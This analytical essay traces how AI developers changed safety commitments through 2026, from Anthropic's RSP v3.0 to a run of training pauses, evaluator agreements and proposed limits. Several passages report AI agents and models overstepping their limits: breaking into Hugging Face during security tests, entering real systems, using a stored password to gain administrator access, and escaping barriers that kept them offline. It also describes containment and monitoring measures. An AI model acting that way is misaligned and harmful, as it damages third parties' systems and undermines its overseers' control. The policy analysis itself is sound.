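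Others had taken the promise literally. One commenter replying to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, though the policy had always allowed for revision and had an exception for cases where rivals were careless. He objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable, because companies would then be afraid to admit mistakes.

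Williams and Freund, in the GovAI analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were negative at first and became more positive. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and defends the release anyway would attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments because it would have been costly.

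Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have heeded such a warning while the evidence was ambiguous, and thinks it might have looked like a false alarm. He also rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a mutual pause to a race. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat Anthropic's pause as a chance to overtake it.

Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. Karnofsky also considered publishing the new policy as a plan for what would happen if Anthropic ever used the exception. He thought this would not have been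 obviously wrong, but feared that two incompatible plans would confuse staff.

Much of the disagreement is about what the promise achieved while nobody had to act on it. Karnofsky believes no frontier developer would have paused for long because of such a policy, so admitting this loses little, and staff can now report a dangerous capability without forcing the company to stop. But such a report now has weaker consequences. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest promises it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

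### Whether rivals followed

Both sides expected other companies to react. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, especially those on pausing, without adding any transparency. Karnofsky hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, including the reports and roadmaps.

Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind kept its comparison with rivals' models, and Meta presented its new document as stricter than the old one. OpenAI did not replace its Preparedness Framework between February and July. It announced a rewrite in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether xAI or Microsoft revised their frameworks between February and July.

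None of these documented changes loosens a stopping rule, and no company has publicly cited Anthropic's decision as a reason for its own. This is weak evidence against quick imitation, because five months is a short time and Google DeepMind and Meta may have drafted most of their April documents before Anthropic published version 3.0. A more reliable test would compare each framework's passages on stopping before and after February 2026, since a small change from "will" to "may" is easy to miss.

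Rivals also had less to withdraw. According to METR, xAI had no conditions for halting development as of December 2025. Google DeepMind's policy had always let it add "additional protocols" instead of stopping, and OpenAI's already had a competitor clause. A company with a flexible rule can act as Anthropic now does without changing its policy.

Anthropic's change brought it closer to its rivals. Google DeepMind had written a year earlier that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic could have borrowed this idea from Google DeepMind, but the idea was older. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original concept in 2023, and he quotes a passage from METR's outline that suggested an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead. A developer using the exception would have to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. METR is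 therefore a possible common source for the competitor clauses as well as for the frameworks. Karnofsky's move to Anthropic also shows how a person can bring an idea from an adviser to a developer without one company copying another.

Version 3.0 contains one written promise to imitate a more careful competitor, which OpenAI's competitor clause lacks. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to do as well, though it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

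## Matching pauses and pledges, July to December 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nearly five months later developers began pausing. From July to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training, held back models and agreed to let outsiders examine their work, sometimes within days of each other. Google and Meta did much less of this in public.

The table shows which company took each step first and which came next. Coming next does not prove copying.

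| Step | First | Next | Gap | What the next company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished model | Anthropic, February to June | OpenAI, reported 28 September | About seven months after Anthropic began | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Pausing riskier training | OpenAI, announced 18 August | Anthropic, announced 31 August | 13 days | Paused its riskier training environments and some security tests |
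| Warning that developers must slow down | OpenAI's chief scientist, 6 September | Anthropic's chief executive, 12 September | 6 days | Published a three-step plan |
| Promising access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic, 12 September | OpenAI | Same weekend | Promised to do the same |
| Stopping or delaying work on its most capable models | OpenAI, 20 September | Anthropic, disclosed 26 October | 36 days | Delayed the start of training for a new model |
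| Agreeing terms with evaluators | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, 16 November | Two to seven weeks | Signed agreements with four organisations |
| Publishing perplexity scores | OpenAI, 22 November | Microsoft | Within days | Published one score |
| Calling for limits on the most advanced AI | Anthropic, 30 November | OpenAI, 30 November | Hours | Called for common limits, without a new pause |

### The summer pauses

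In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' cybersecurity abilities. Other developers soon admitted to similar failures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI had also suspended a different model that month or earlier. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a trial of a model built for long tasks among a small group of the company's staff. The model failed in ways that the usual tests had not revealed, so OpenAI cut off access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

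Staff were pressing for more. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to pace AI development. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for computer security. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but much of its other work on Astra had to wait until the company moved it to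 more secure systems.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework at the same time. According to The Free Press Journal, the company said its new safety measures were not solely a response to Hugging Face but part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable. The models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The rewrite came six months after Anthropic rebuilt its own policy, but OpenAI described tougher safeguards, whereas Anthropic had loosened its rule on stopping.

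Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had found that four of its models had entered real computer systems during security tests, because a testing environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and in one a model used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training environments. The pause lasted several weeks, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced its own.

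### September's promises

In a 6 September essay hosted on OpenAI's website, Pachocki argued that AI could become very dangerous without exceeding people in everything. He wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

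Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but only taking enough time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm that they are.

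Altman soon promised that OpenAI would adopt the evaluator measure too. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote that "Dario is right" but gave no details, as *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports.

Altman's promise is the best-documented case of imitation in these months. He committed OpenAI to a rival's specific proposal, in much the same terms, before the company could have studied how it would work. The change was smaller than it might seem because OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years and METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not made a comparable start on Amodei's other two steps, and Altman's promise did not cover them.

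On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a way around the barriers that kept it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

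OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in training, but Anthropic had earlier been the first to withhold a finished model. Amodei wrote in an October social media post that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and probably given up much of a lead of several months. The post is quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company.

### From a promise to an accord

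On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later wrote that the accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's promise on evaluators.

Anthropic agreed in October that METR would assess its models and safety practices. On 16 November, 65 days after Amodei's original proposal, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo would test whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI said that the evaluators could see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models when their work required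 it.

Both companies have so far delivered less than Amodei proposed. thezvi judges that evaluators have useful access but less than an employee would have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI was at first matching a rival, but it also linked its four agreements to the White House Accord, which six companies had signed. A similar step by Google or Meta would therefore now be weak evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

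In September, OpenAI also promised to work with other leading developers on a voluntary effort to write standards, "with or without government support". It wanted international standards to cover when AI development should slow or stop. This partly overlaps with the accord, whose signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices. But at the end of November, OpenAI was still calling for common standards and had not named a body to write them.

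### OpenAI explains its safety reviews

OpenAI published an account of its safety reviews on 18 November. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it, because it cannot yet trust the model's intentions. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of other strong models try to break out. Once a model reaches staff or customers, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

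The company also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would make a short pause much easier to carry out, but it would not reduce the commercial loss from a long one.

At a conference in New York the same day, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. He replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing". According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he called for shared standards and more openness between competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

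If Altman is right, neither company could have copied much of the other's safety work directly, though each could copy what the other announced.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Four days later, on 22 November, Pachocki tried to give developers something they could compare. He published OpenAI's scores for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen before. The model reads the material one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

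perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell on its main test set from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

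Pachocki argued that new abilities have appeared as this score fell, although nobody knew in advance which would appear at which level. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and it began getting answers in quick succession after switching to a model that scored about 0.76. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past one until they can monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, and cited Amodei's September essay in support of shared safeguards.

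A limit of this kind has an advantage over one based on training compute. When better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute, the score stays about the same.

The measure also has serious weaknesses, most of which Pachocki listed himself. Companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also warned that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.

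The last problem could be large in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI's own perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously because of later stages of training, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that improvement.

Microsoft was the first rival to publish a score of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, supported OpenAI's effort and gave 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Microsoft used the same test data as OpenAI, but Suleyman warned that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. OpenAI draws the data from its private code, so most outsiders could not repeat the measurement.

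Microsoft copied the disclosure but did not accept a limit. Pachocki had not proposed a specific limit or a date for one, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, so others had no number to adopt. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

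Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would take up nearly half of a three-month lead if it carried through to the release date.

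Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, in the documents for its stock-market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. This was almost certainly the same delay, so investors had known about it for five weeks.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research may continue. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer, which an agency could extend.

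Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. Anthropic's rule would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days, while the proposed law would lengthen it by 50% to 75%, to between 180 and 210 days. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Amodei says that even 14 days stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may extend the period.

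Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether they could still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

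The statement announced no new pause. It cited the September pause, which Altman and Brockman said had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing what standards other companies followed.

| | What the company did | What it proposed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; paused general releases of new frontier models; set itself a 14-day wait; agreed to an assessment by METR | A law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their successors |
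| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and work on its most capable models for 11 days; held back GPT-6.1 Astra; published perplexity scores; signed agreements with four evaluators | Common limits based on perplexity and other tests; proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each limit |

Each company asked the industry to do more than the company had done alone. Such requests can be sincere, because a precaution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals take it too. But the proposals don't reliably predict how each company will behave if nobody else agrees.

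### Developers that did not follow

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta had taken a precaution similar to OpenAI's but did not endorse a joint one. A month earlier, when OpenAI announced its first training pause, PYMNTS had contrasted the two companies under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

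Google kept releasing models, launching four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Anthropic. The same page quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google had joined a shared commitment by signing the White House Accord, but it announced no pause to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Musk supported Amodei, but there is no documented pause at Musk's company either.

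OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before it sold shares to the public. It delayed work on a model that would earn money later but still released models that could earn money immediately. Outsiders cannot check how long the delay was, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start the work. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did change its schedule, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble.

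### Anthropic's listing and one day's share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. Investors had paid $83 a share in the initial sale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* had reported an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion. In the listing documents, Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

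There is little sign that a shortage of money influenced the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calculates from the same documents that the company had about $131 billion available and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to future computing power, so it still depended on rapid growth. OpenAI made the opposite choice about a listing. Altman said on 12 September that going public that year would be "ill-advised", citing the work still to do on safety, although OpenAI could still raise money privately.

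Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of 30 November, but one day's price is poor evidence that investors rewarded the company for caution. The shares had already risen more than 10% before Amodei announced anything, from below $83 during the previous week to a close of about $91.50 on the last trading day. The October documents had also already disclosed the delay.

Anthropic's share price may have risen for other reasons. Investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well. Tech Trenches also says that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic's shares to its global indexes at that day's close. If so, some funds would have had to buy the shares, and the price might have risen without Amodei's essay. The 8% figure comes from early trading, and the price could have changed by the close.

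### Copying, shock, regulation or publicity

A shared shock best explains the pauses of August and September. OpenAI and Anthropic had each seen their own models enter other people's systems, which was reason enough to stop and check their defences without a rival's example. Rivals may still have influenced how much each company admitted. Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face, and disclosing such an incident is less embarrassing once another company has done so.

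Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei denies that an incident caused it. Anthropic may have decided that its weights needed better protection. But by the time it disclosed the delay, OpenAI had paused training twice and held back a model, which made it less risky for Anthropic to slow down. In October, thezvi had read the listing documents as saying that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would not pace development alone. Anthropic has not said that OpenAI's example influenced it, but the example could have done so even if nobody at Anthropic thought OpenAI had better judgement.

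Fear of regulation probably affected the timing of some announcements. By September, lawmakers in both American parties were demanding safeguards. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 in which the company had lost control of its systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations. It announced its four evaluators the same day. It could hardly have negotiated four agreements in a day, so the lawsuit did not cause them, though the company may have chosen that day to announce them. The companies also wanted some kinds of regulation, which would bind competitors that had not paused. Like David Sacks, Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that such rules would shut out newcomers.

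Publicity is the explanation that best fits the speed of the replies. The two companies answered each other's statements within hours or a weekend, but OpenAI took 65 days to name its evaluators. OpenAI's statement of 30 November also repeated much of what Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. OpenAI might have rushed to publish the statement after Amodei's essay, but can hardly have developed all of it in response.

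The companies' shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of copying. OpenAI wrote in November that it was "pacing" its model development, two months after Amodei used the word in his title. But the word had already appeared in July in the staff letter that Pachocki signed, so OpenAI could have taken it from its own chief scientist.
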